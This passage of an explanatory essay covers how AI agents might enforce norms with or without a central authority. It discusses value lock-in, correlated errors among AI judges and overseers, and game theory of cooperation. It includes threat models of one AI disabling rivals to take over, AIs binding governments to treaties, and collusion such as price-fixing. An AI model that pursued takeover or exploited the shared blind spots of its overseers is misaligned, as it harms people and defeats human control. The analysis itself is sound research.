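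The newcomer largely failed to follow the rules when it had only a memory of the last ten debates, even with a frontier model. Adding a separate component that edited its messages to fit the community's norm helped considerably, though results varied with the type of rule. Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced, such as opening each answer with a sonnet, and the newcomer copied the habits along with the rule. Under a 200-word limit, copying left less room for the answer, and accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply. They fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the best model for the editing component. Young children, in contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying has a drawback.

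An enforcer that cannot tell a rule from a habit would punish agents for lacking the habit. The test was hard because the rules were meaningless and the refusals came without explanation. Hadfield's shared source of judgments is supposed to explain refusals, so the result is also some evidence that distributed enforcers need such a source.

### Centralized, distributed and coalitional agents

Richard Ngo, a researcher who left OpenAI to work independently, uses the theory of agency to arrive at a similar mixture of central and distributed elements. Ngo regards a mind, a company or a country as an agent made up of smaller agents. The parts have little autonomy in a *centralized agent* and a lot in a *distributed agent*. Centralized agents are more efficient, while distributed ones are more robust, meaning that they also perform well in situations nobody predicted. Ngo admits that this unpredictability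 makes robustness hard to define formally. Ngo hopes for a *coalitional agent* that has both strengths.

An example of Ngo's shows why agents that disagree cannot simply merge their goals. Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they have. They build a joint agent that maximises a weighted sum of their interests. Suppose there are ten cakes, Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4. If Alice gets *a* cakes, the total is

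0.6*a* + 0.4(10 − *a*) = 4 + 0.2*a*,

which is highest when Alice gets all ten. With equal weights the total is 5 however they divide the cakes, so the joint agent does not care who gets them. No choice of weights makes it prefer an even split. This is a problem for some value handshakes: two AIs that want to divide resources 60 to 40 have to write the division into their agreement, because goals weighted 60 to 40 may give everything to one side.

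Ngo suggests that the parties instead agree on a procedure for making decisions, since they cannot foresee every decision they will face. The procedure should be *incentive-compatible*, meaning each party does best by following it honestly. For instance, when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the cutter does best by cutting evenly. As a hypothesis for larger agents, Ngo sketches a combination of prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to settle values.

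One voting rule that Ngo favours picks a ballot at random, so that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Suppose two agents each value their own favourite at 1, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. If both vote for their favourites, each can expect 0.5, but if both vote for the compromise, each gets 0.7. However, if one agent promises to vote for the compromise and then votes for its favourite, it can expect 0.85 and the other agent 0.35. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agents still need some way to enforce the bargain.

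### Ngo and Dai on agents with identical values

Wei Dai, who has long written about decision theory, asked Ngo how to classify a group of AIs that have no leader but identical values. These AIs would have no reason to lie to one another or to gain at one another's expense. Such a group might form if everyone agreed to adopt the same compromise values, or if copies of one AI coordinated so well that they outcompeted everyone else. Dai thought it misleading to call this group centralized. People under an international organisation are nearly the opposite, since they have a hierarchy but no shared values.

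Ngo answered that sharing values is different from trusting each other. Citizens who all hate a dictator may still fail to act together. They could appoint a leader, but their enemies could impersonate or subvert the leader. They could instead rely on *procedural values* such as honesty, which would help them find out how many others feel the same way. Procedural values can work even among people who want different things, as when the owner of a small-town stall leaves out a box and trusts customers to pay.

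Dai accepted neither example. The citizens are mostly selfish, and each would rather someone else took the risk. Dai meant AIs that rank all possible histories of the world in the same order, which even exact copies would not do if each cared about its own survival. The stall works because someone might see a thief, and a person's reputation in a small town is worth more than the goods. Dai doubted that a habit of honesty would add much when the stakes were high.

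Ngo agreed that the dictatorship was only the nearest real-world case, but argued that identical values are not enough if the agents are unsure they have them. Suppose one AI can produce 10 units of good with some resource, and a second could produce 12 if it has the same values but nothing of use if it doesn't. The first should hand over the resource only if it is more than 83% sure that their values match, or about 92% sure if a mismatch would lead to 12 units of harm. Below that level, each AI prefers to keep what it has, and the usual dilemmas return. Ngo also thinks that groups train procedural values into their members, whereas game theory usually derives an agent's conduct from its goals.

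Dai is right about agents that know they are alike, and Ngo is right about agents that are alike but cannot confirm it. Much therefore depends on whether agents can verify that they are alike. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, a funder of AI research, describes proposals for programs that read each other's code and cooperate because each can check how the other will respond. Copies of one model could perhaps show that they are copies, but it is harder for rival models to show that they share values, because having a neural network's code does not reveal what the network values.

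### Whether many powers can last

Another participant in the discussion with Ngo thought a world of many powerful AIs would not last long enough for any of this to matter. It would end once one AI could stop the others from advancing, because even a well-meaning AI could not let a rival with different values overtake it. If a few AIs reached that point together, they would join forces to hold back the rest.

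Leibo and colleagues want the other powers to restrain a growing one in time, but those powers may not have long to act. Suppose ten equal powers each grow by 10% per period until one starts growing by 20%. 26 periods later, it is stronger than the other nine together. If only six of the nine are willing to oppose it, they have to act within 20 periods, and if only three are willing, within 12. Early on, the fast grower may have done nothing that looks like an offence.

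*Multipolar AI is Underrated* accepts that takeover attempts could keep a multipolar world unstable, and that competing groups can get stuck in outcomes none of them wants. But it argues that pursuing a single authority is also destabilising. Rivals with nuclear weapons have a reason to attack first if they believe one project is about to take control of the world, and competition for the top position tends to favour the ruthless. Another participant in the Ngo discussion expected plural arrangements to break down eventually, but thought them worth understanding because the rules of any stable order that follows will probably be written while they last.

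### A party that rejects every norm

Many of the sanctions these writers describe withhold something, such as trade, information or a good name, so they do not work on a party that does not need it. *Institutional AI* raises the related difficulty that AI systems may lack the moral commitments, emotions and concern for reputation that make informal penalties effective among people. It proposes explicit detection, with penalties larger than the gain from a breach, but a strong enough party can refuse the penalty.

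Leibo and colleagues list coercion among the things that keep societies stable. But the federal government that enforced desegregation was stronger than the communities resisting it, and a polycentric order has no such body above its members. The members would have to combine against an offender, and agree beforehand which offences justify this, who must join and who bears the burden. They would then have a short common code backed by their combined force, which might already count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition.

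*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) accepts that some decisions, including those about a shared safety policy, eventually require settling some disagreements, and asks how to make the resulting agreement legitimate. A fair procedure may help, though a party that rejects every norm will reject the procedure too. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that a procedure can reduce conflict over authority without correcting badly specified goals or making opaque systems easier to understand, and that those with more power and expertise will have more influence over it.

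One LessWrong reader considered an AI so powerful that nobody could sanction it. The reader suggested that getting such an AI to follow human norms anyway may not be very different from giving it a bare minimum of human values, such as not killing people. If so, distributed enforcement works on the most powerful party only if that party already holds some of the values that enforcement was meant to protect.

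## Lock-in and the correction of mistakes

An effective enforcer makes everyone follow the rules, including mistaken ones. In the past such mistakes rarely lasted forever, because rulers died and regimes fell. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI could let a society keep its values for millions of years.

They assume *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They define a feature of society as locked in once its long-run outcome has gone from uncertain to fairly predictable, even if people could still change it. For example, a government might be free to repeal a law but almost certain never to do so.

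### How AI could make values permanent

The argument starts with how values are stored. Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind that had spent years learning what the founders meant, and start a fresh copy whenever a new kind of case arose. If copies were kept in many places, some would survive any local disaster. Comparing copies would also make small errors easy to repair. If each stored digit has a 1% chance of being altered by random damage, the majority of three copies gives the wrong digit about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%.

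The institution also has to act on its values. Human institutions rely on people who also want other things, such as status or survival. AGI systems could do all the work instead, if somebody solves the *alignment problem* of making an AI reliably pursue the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because human-level systems would be enough and an institution that could ban rival AI would have time for slow and expensive methods. Its systems might still change their values as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could reset them often to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put hard decisions to a majority vote of many copies.

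That leaves disruption from outside or below. Finnveden and colleagues go through the causes that have ended or changed past regimes and ask whether each would still operate.

| Source of change | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A world government or a single dominant power |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the course of the Soviet Union and China | AI systems that do not age, and perhaps medicine that stops ageing in humans |
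| New technology | Farming favoured hierarchy over equality | A lead too large for any invention to overturn, or no major inventions left to make |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI systems in the army and police |

Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Loyal AI systems would probably matter more than an end to ageing, since they could also watch everyone else. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall enough for a dominant institution to afford an AI observer for every person.

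They are fairly sure about storage and about a dominant institution's ability to defend itself, but less sure that AI systems would stay faithful. They think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it meets aliens.

All of this concerns what is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that anyone will build such an institution, and they think that perhaps almost nobody would want one that could not be changed later. People might also reach similar conclusions about what is good after thinking for long enough. Finnveden and colleagues also do not claim that stability is always bad. A society might want to make basic rights permanent, or to resist every source of change except democratic votes and moral reflection. An institution that no revolution could overthrow could still let its citizens change it by voting.

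### Repairing drift and discovering mistakes

"Error correction" can mean restoring a damaged copy to match the original or finding out that the original was wrong, and an institution may be very good at one and very bad at the other.

Suppose that the founders of an institution believe AI systems cannot suffer, and they write a rule that owners may treat them however they like. Ten thousand copies of an AI store this rule, and when a hardware fault corrupts one copy, the others restore it. Years later, one copy that has spent a long time studying minds concludes that some AI systems do suffer. It now disagrees with all the others, just as a damaged copy would. Finnveden and colleagues' list of warning signs includes an AI that endorses something its less-informed versions strongly reject, and an AI whose internal activity shows doubt about the founding principles. An AI that had discovered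 a moral mistake would show both signs. If the institution resets it to correct the drift, the discovery is also erased.

An institution that feared drift enough could go further and build simple AI systems to recognise a troubling argument and keep every other system from encountering it, or stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Even an incoherent set of values could then last. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would do this, and they warn that the methods they describe would block welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones.

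One way to have both kinds of correction is to preserve a procedure instead of its results. The ten thousand copies could protect the rule that citizens vote every five years and leave everything else to the vote. Yudkowsky's initial dynamic had a similar structure. But the procedure itself can be mistaken. If the founders gave AI systems no vote because they thought such systems couldn't suffer, the voters may never hear from the systems this exclusion harms.

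Distributed enforcement offers another way to correct mistakes. If several independent bodies judge what counts as drift, one may listen to a dissenting AI system that the others would have reset. This can work only if the bodies don't all make the same mistakes.

### Judges that err together

Suppose five independent judges each decide one case in ten wrongly. The majority is wrong when at least three of them err, which has a probability of

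10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. If the five judges always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and four of them might as well stay at home. For the cases in between, suppose that the judges reach one shared verdict in a fraction *c* of cases and decide independently in the rest. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then also *c*.

| Correlation of errors | Wrong majority, five judges | Wrong majority, nine judges |
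|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Adding judges greatly reduces the error rate if they are independent, but barely reduces it otherwise. With a correlation of 0.4 between judges, the error rate never falls below 4%, however many judges are added.

AI judges that share a model are near the bottom of this table. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.7. By a standard formula, *N* forecasters whose errors have correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4. The figure was almost the same for five copies as for forty. Combining different models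 lowered the correlation to 0.4, which made ten forecasters equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

Much of the correlation came from training on which of two answers people prefer. Hadfield criticised this and other ways of giving an AI values. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving agents shared values this way may therefore also lead them to make the same mistakes. However, Begin and colleagues tested factual questions, and the results might differ for moral judgments.

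Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. On one set of sentences, they were right only 91% of the time when they were unanimous, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters.

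These models are older than current ones, but better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, among more than 350 models, the more accurate ones had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

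A majority vote can suppress a correct minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them at least one correct model was outvoted. An institution that treated every minority view as drift would have reset the correct models in those cases.

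Two overseers can check each other instead of voting, but they can still miss errors they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive the chance that both accept the same false claim. If each wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance is 1% + 9% × *ρ*. In tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet with one method of reading a model's internal activity, the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each overseer's accuracy mattered more than whether the two came from the same family.

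Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that does not require knowing the correct answers. Both overseers judge two opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Overseers that accept both claims must be wrong about one. But the check misses overseers that accept the false claim and reject the true one, and overseers trained to be consistent make nearly all their errors this way. Testing a value system for contradictions has the same weakness, because a system without contradictions can still be wrong.

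Distributed enforcers may also need to act differently from one another, for example by inspecting different places. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When they rewarded two players for giving different answers, copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for humans. When they rewarded matching, the copies matched 72% of the time and humans 31%. Inspectors built on one model might therefore agree easily on a common rule but also leave the same places unwatched. A central office could avoid this by assigning each inspector a different area.

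### One superintelligence or several

Independence also matters for the claim that humans would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this claim in a draft, *The Polarity Problem*. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people might protect themselves by joining a coalition, as small states do.

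The second outcome depends on the AIs turning out friendly or unfriendly independently of one another. If each of 20 independent AIs has a 10% chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the same training methods produce all 20, so that they either all share a flaw or all lack it, the chance remains 10%. A friendly minority also needs enough power to affect the outcome. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference for several AIs tentative, because long wars between the AIs could kill humans as bystanders.

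Most of the draft asks which outcome is more likely. The basic model has an AI that develops first and tries to disable a second before the second can protect itself. The result depends on three lengths of time:

- **Lag time:** how far the second AI's development starts behind the first's.
- **Attack time:** how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out an attack once it is able to.
- **Defence time:** how long the second AI needs to prepare a defence once it is able to.

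The first AI wins if the attack time is shorter than the lag time plus the defence time. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The defence is ready after 101 days, one day too late, and a single power remains. If scarce computing power makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready after 126, so both AIs survive. The time either AI needs to become capable makes no difference, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

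In a later version, the first AI attacks only if it expects to gain. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 40. It will attack if its chance of success is above one in three. If the other AIs would respond with sanctions that lower the value of a failed attack to 0, the chance has to be above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failure worse for the attacker and keeping each AI unsure whether it is ahead. Having more AIs, with different weaknesses, would also make a takeover harder, but they hesitate to recommend it because it could make all of the AIs harder to align and would make it harder for humans to detect and disable a dangerous one.

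The model assumes that the AIs cannot bargain. The weaker one has little reason to make concessions, since the stronger could accept them and attack anyway. A value handshake that both sides could verify would remove this reason for withholding concessions. The model also stops after one round, so it doesn't cover what happens to the survivors' values afterward.

### Lock-in without a centre

If several powers survive, a shorter defence time makes it more likely that no AI can conquer the rest and that each keeps what it held at the start. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, applies this to space. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims it first could keep it indefinitely, and a careless rule for dividing up the stars could shape everything afterwards.

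Treaties can have the same effect. Two countries could design all their military and police AIs to uphold a treaty, and inspect each other's systems to confirm this. Neither country could then break the treaty, even without a higher authority to enforce it. If the AIs would uphold it even against the wishes of both governments, the two countries could change it only if its text allowed them to.

Values could also stop changing within each community. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may need new generations who grow up without too much pressure to share their elders' views. Once people can choose the values of the AIs they create, and perhaps of their children, each community could pass on its current morality unchanged. Moral progress might then stop in every community, even if the communities differed from one another as much as Leibo and colleagues want.

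Sometimes everyone wants to leave an arrangement but nobody can do so alone. Suppose ten companies exchange reports of their agents' misconduct in a format that has no field for harm to outsiders, although a better format exists. Each company gets a benefit of 1 from every other company that shares its format if that format is the old one, and 1.5 if it is the new one. Everyone now gets 9 and would get 13.5 if all switched, but a company that switches alone gets nothing. A company gains by switching only once four others have switched. The old format can therefore last until someone organises a joint move, even though no company prefers it. Alexander's country of electric shocks is the extreme case, since its citizens also punish anyone who proposes a change.

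Finnveden and colleagues think values might stabilise by default, without a world government, if technology had matured, people no longer died, anyone could easily align an AI with any goal, and AIs with different goals were equally good at gaining resources. The last condition contradicts the selection argument that caring systems lose ground to others. If it held, neither kindness nor cruelty would put an AI at a disadvantage.

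### Amendment, expiry and exit

An amendment rule lets a society correct its laws, but it is hard to decide how many parties must agree. Suppose ten parties vote on an improvement, and each independently has a 90% chance of recognising it as one. The improvement passes 35% of the time if the vote must be unanimous, and 99% of the time if only seven of the ten must agree. If the proposal is instead harmful, and each party independently has a 30% chance of mistaking it for an improvement, it almost never passes under unanimity and passes about 1% of the time with seven votes required. Requiring seven votes looks much better, but only because the parties judge independently. If they all relied on the same AI adviser, the harmful proposal would pass 30% of the time under either rule.

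Under an amendment rule, a bad law stays until enough people agree to remove it. A *sunset clause* instead ends the law on a fixed date unless people renew it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends such clauses for major new laws and institutions, especially on questions that people are not yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have. The law could expire after 20 years, or after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation, since they might fit decades of change into a few months. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements opened after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade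 countries other than the United States to join.

An expiry date does not help if those in power control its renewal. The essay on path-dependence describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and halves that risk in each later period, its chance of ruling forever is about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the government would be certain to fall eventually. Courts or rivals that can keep the risk from shrinking therefore matter more than the expiry date.

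Some agreements also lose their purpose if they expire. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that not every lasting commitment should be delayed, because some deals depend on neither side knowing how things will turn out. Two countries that each have an even chance of dominating the world after AGI might both prefer a guaranteed half. Once one of them has won, it has no selfish reason to share, so the deal has to be binding before then. A post about this work, *Should we make grand deals about post AGI outcomes*, suggests that the parties should have to show that they understand the deal, should stake only a limited part of future resources, and should be able to void a deal that was clearly misconceived when they made it. The winner would have an incentive to call the deal misconceived, so someone else would have to judge whether it was.

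A right of exit lets people abandon a bad rule without persuading the majority. It can also help those who stay, because they can see how the leavers get on. Finnveden and colleagues mention the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. To last, a dominant institution would have to stop people from settling unclaimed parts of space, where they could build a rival. But exit does little for anyone who cannot leave, such as an AI whose owner controls the computers it runs on. It can also defeat a rule that has to cover everyone, such as a ban on engineered plagues, because even one community that leaves puts the whole world at risk.

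## What game theory says about enforcement with and without a centre

Selfish agents keep a rule only if each does best by keeping it when the others do. Game theorists call this an *equilibrium*, a state in which no party can gain by changing only its own conduct. In the earlier table, Alder and Birch get 2 each if both are honest and 1 each if both exaggerate. If only one exaggerates, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, the only equilibrium of a single meeting without enforcement is for both to exaggerate. Enforcement has to make honesty an equilibrium too, and it can do so with or without a central party.

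### Retaliation without a centre

Suppose Alder and Birch meet repeatedly, and after each round there is a chance *δ* of another. Each is honest until the other exaggerates, and then exaggerates forever. If Birch exaggerates, it gains 1 in that round, because it gets 3 instead of 2. It then loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 2. The expected number of later rounds is

*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + … = *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

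which is at least 1 if *δ* is at least one half. Above that level, exaggerating costs Birch more than it gains. In their experiments, Tewolde and colleagues set *δ* at 0.8, which means four further rounds on average, so cheating once would cost 4 to gain 1.

Alder's threat is credible, because once both agents expect exaggeration, neither can do better than exaggerate. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if carrying out any of its threats would be in the agents' interest. But cooperation lasts only if the agents don't know which round is the last. In a known final round, neither can be punished later, so both exaggerate. Since they will exaggerate in the final round whatever happens, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

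Permanent retaliation is harsh, since one misread figure ends cooperation for good. With *δ* at 0.8, two rounds of retaliation are enough to deter exaggeration, because the offender loses 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 on average. One round is not enough, because the offender loses only 0.8. Poor detection makes deterrence harder. If Alder notices only one exaggeration in four, even permanent retaliation works only when *δ* is at least 0.8.

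### A mediator and a contract

A mediator can bring about cooperation in a single meeting. Suppose it announces that it will declare honest figures if both agents delegate to it, but will exaggerate for an agent if only that agent delegates. Alder's payoffs are then as follows.

| Alder's choice | Birch delegates | Birch is honest | Birch exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Exaggerate | 1 | 3 | 1 |
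| Be honest | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Alder never does worse by delegating than by exaggerating, and does better if Birch delegates too. Alder only has to trust the mediator, not Birch. The agents can still set the rules. Tewolde and colleagues had agents propose plans for the mediator and choose one by vote.

This plan works only if everyone delegates, which is less likely in a large group. If each of 20 agents independently delegates with 95% probability, all of them do so only 36% of the time. A plan that still worked with a few holdouts would be less vulnerable to mistakes, but it would also give each agent a reason to hold out.

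A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both agents sign a contract requiring anyone who exaggerates against an honest partner to pay that partner an amount *t*. If Birch is honest, Alder gets 2 by being honest and 3 − *t* by exaggerating. If Birch exaggerates, Alder gets *t* by being honest and 1 by exaggerating. Honesty is better for Alder in both cases if *t* is more than 1.

Someone has to detect the breach and collect the payment. If the collector catches only one exaggeration in four, the payment has to exceed 4. A cheat earns 3 in the round, so it may be unable to pay. Both parties also have to accept the contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work showing that unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

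### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a single theorem for repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. It applies to any game that has an equilibrium and also an outcome that every player prefers to it. With a mediator or a contract, the players can obtain the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. They can also do so through repetition if another round is likely enough. The same holds for reputation, where agents change partners every round but can see what each partner did before, if the records are also sufficiently detailed. All the proofs rely on the threat that everyone will return to the worse equilibrium if anyone departs from the agreed path.

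The theorem shows that cooperation can last, but not that agents will reach it. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If Birch is going to exaggerate and reject every contract whatever Alder does, Alder gains nothing by being honest, delegating or signing.

Much therefore depends on what agents expect of one another. Suppose Alder thinks that Birch will either cooperate until someone cheats or always exaggerate. With *δ* at 0.8, Alder gains 3 by starting honestly if Birch is the first type and loses 1 if Birch is the second, so starting honestly is worthwhile if Alder thinks the first type is at least 25% likely. With *δ* at 0.6, the gain falls to 0.5, so the probability has to be at least two thirds. In the theorem, the four mechanisms are equally capable, but in experiments with language models they produced very different amounts of cooperation.

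When two agents meet only once, exaggerating is still the better choice after they exchange non-binding promises. It remains so if one agent publicly commits itself in advance or an outside adviser recommends honesty to both. A shared code of values that no agent holds and nobody enforces would not change this either.

The theorem also doesn't account for anyone outside the game. In one of the games that Tewolde and colleagues use, two sellers undercut each other until each earns 2, although each would earn 5 if both kept their prices high. Cooperation in this game means fixing prices at the customers' expense. A mechanism that can sustain honest trade can sustain price-fixing just as well, and Tewolde and colleagues warn about this kind of collusion.

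### Who bears the cost of punishment

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent loses nothing by punishing a cheat, because exaggerating is already its best reply to an agent that exaggerates. Most other penalties do involve some loss for the punisher, as Alder's audit and boycott did.

Suppose ten buyers would each gain 0.5 if one of them punished a cheat, and punishing costs the punisher 1. The group would gain 4, but the punisher would lose 0.5 while the other nine each gained 0.5 without doing anything. Every buyer prefers to leave the punishing to someone else, so nobody punishes and the cheating continues. This is the second-order free-rider problem. It also appeared among language-model agents in a simulated market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) found that costly peer sanctions did worst of eight arrangements, though they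 ran each only once.

One answer is a *metanorm*, a norm requiring members to penalise anyone who fails to punish. In the example, a buyer whose turn it is to punish saves 0.5 by refusing, so a penalty of more than 0.5 would change its choice. That penalty needs an enforcer too, as in the series of check and reaction norms described earlier, but here a single rule can cover every level by making anyone who broke it last time a legitimate target for punishment next time.

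Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, prove that such a rule can work even if traders keep changing partners. A trader that cheats must deal honestly with its next partner while that partner cheats it, and is then back in good standing. A trader that refuses this penalty, or fails to cheat an offender, is treated as an offender. With the payoffs used here, a trader that cheats gains 1 and then loses 2 in the next round, so the rule holds if *δ* is at least one half, the same threshold as for two agents that always meet each other. But the rule works only if traders know how everyone else has behaved.

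They also have to tell a punishment from an offence. Suppose Birch cheats Alder, Cedar cheats Birch in return, and Alder next deals with Cedar. If Alder sees only that Cedar cheated its last partner, Cedar looks no different from Birch. Agents would then avoid punishing, to protect their own records. *Higher-order reputation* solves this by also showing what an agent's partners had done, what their partners had done, and so on.

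The theorem for reputation relies on such records. Its proof uses a rule called Standing, which gives an agent a bad label only if it fails to cooperate when its partners are all in good standing, so Cedar keeps its good label. A stricter rule could also give a bad label to any agent that cooperates with a known cheat, which would make second-order free-riding an offence. Under either rule, as Tewolde and colleagues note, everyone has to correctly judge a dispute between two other agents. One wrong label can lead to more, because it changes whether later acts count as punishment or cheating.

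The group can instead pay someone to punish. If the ten buyers contribute 0.1 each, they cover the cost of 1, and each is 0.4 better off. But each would do even better if only the other nine paid, so the group has to make the fee compulsory or tie it to something members want for themselves.

### A judge without police

Milgrom and colleagues take the second approach in a model inspired by the *law merchant*, the commercial law of medieval Europe. Merchants came from distant towns and might never meet again. A judge could rule on a dispute but could not seize the goods of someone who had already left. The model works like this:

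1. Before a deal, a trader pays the judge to find out whether the other party has a bad record.
2. If the other party cheats, the trader can bring a complaint, but only if it made this enquiry.
3. The judge hears the evidence and may order the cheat to pay.
4. If the cheat doesn't pay, later traders learn of this when they enquire, and they boycott it.

Traders enquire to protect themselves, but their enquiries also spread the information needed for the boycott and earn the judge fees even when there are no disputes.

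Suppose each enquiry costs 0.2, so that honest trade brings in 1.8, while a trader with a bad record gets only 1. With *δ* at 0.8, a good record is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. A cheat will pay any judgment of up to 3.2 to keep its record clean, and a judgment of more than 1 is enough to deter cheating. But with *δ* at 0.5, a good record is worth only 0.8, so a trader does better to cheat and accept the boycott. The enquiry cost raises the lowest workable *δ* from 0.5 to about 0.56. Milgrom and colleagues likewise find that the system works only if its costs are low enough relative to how often merchants trade and how much they earn.

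This model centralises record-keeping and judging, while victims report offences and traders carry out the boycott. The fairs that inspired it may have been more centralised, since their judges were princely officials, according to Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs Lessons for Development* (2015).

### One body to classify, many to punish

Milgrom and colleagues assume that all traders agree on what counts as cheating. *What Is Law?* by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast (2012) drops that assumption. Suppose Alder and Birch both buy chips from one supplier, which sometimes saves money by changing the packaging or the delivery date. Whether a change harms a buyer depends on details of that buyer's business that neither the supplier nor the other buyer can see. No authority can punish the supplier, and only a boycott by both buyers is strong enough to deter it.

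Hadfield and Weingast add an institution whose only power is to classify conduct. When a buyer complains, the institution announces whether the delivery was wrongful, and it publishes enough of its reasoning for everyone to predict its later rulings. If it finds the delivery wrongful, both buyers stop buying for one round. The announcements let the buyers coordinate this boycott, but they would not make anyone honest if the parties met only once.

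Birch has a reason to give up a round of trade over a wrong done to Alder, because joining the boycott shows that Birch still supports the system. If Birch kept buying, Alder and the supplier would conclude that it had given up on the system. The supplier would then stop fearing a joint boycott, and Birch would lose its own protection. Second-order free-riding is impossible in this model because punishment fails unless both buyers take part.

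For example, suppose Birch pays 7 for chips that are worth 10 to it, but without deterrence one delivery in ten is worthless. Its average profit is 2 per round, which it gives up by boycotting. Deterring every bad delivery would add 1 per round, or 4 over the expected future if *δ* is 0.8. If the institution condemns only a share *r* of what Birch considers wrongful, the gain is 4*r*, so Birch joins the boycott only if *r* is at least one half. Alder makes a similar calculation, and the institution has to satisfy both of them.

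Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why legal systems tend to have rules that are general, stable and public, and why courts hear arguments from the parties. Buyers won't make sacrifices today for an institution whose future rulings they can't predict. The model also shows why enforcers need the single source of judgments that Hadfield wants for AI agents. If Alder and Birch followed different authorities, one might keep buying because it read the case differently, and the other could not tell whether it had done so for that reason or because it no longer supported the institution.

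The institution has to satisfy only those whose help is needed for enforcement. Hadfield and Weingast point out that if two members of an elite can deter the seller by themselves, the rules may leave wrongs done to a peasant unpunished. By the same logic, if AI agents could discipline one another without human help, the system would give them no reason to protect people.

### What a contract cannot cover

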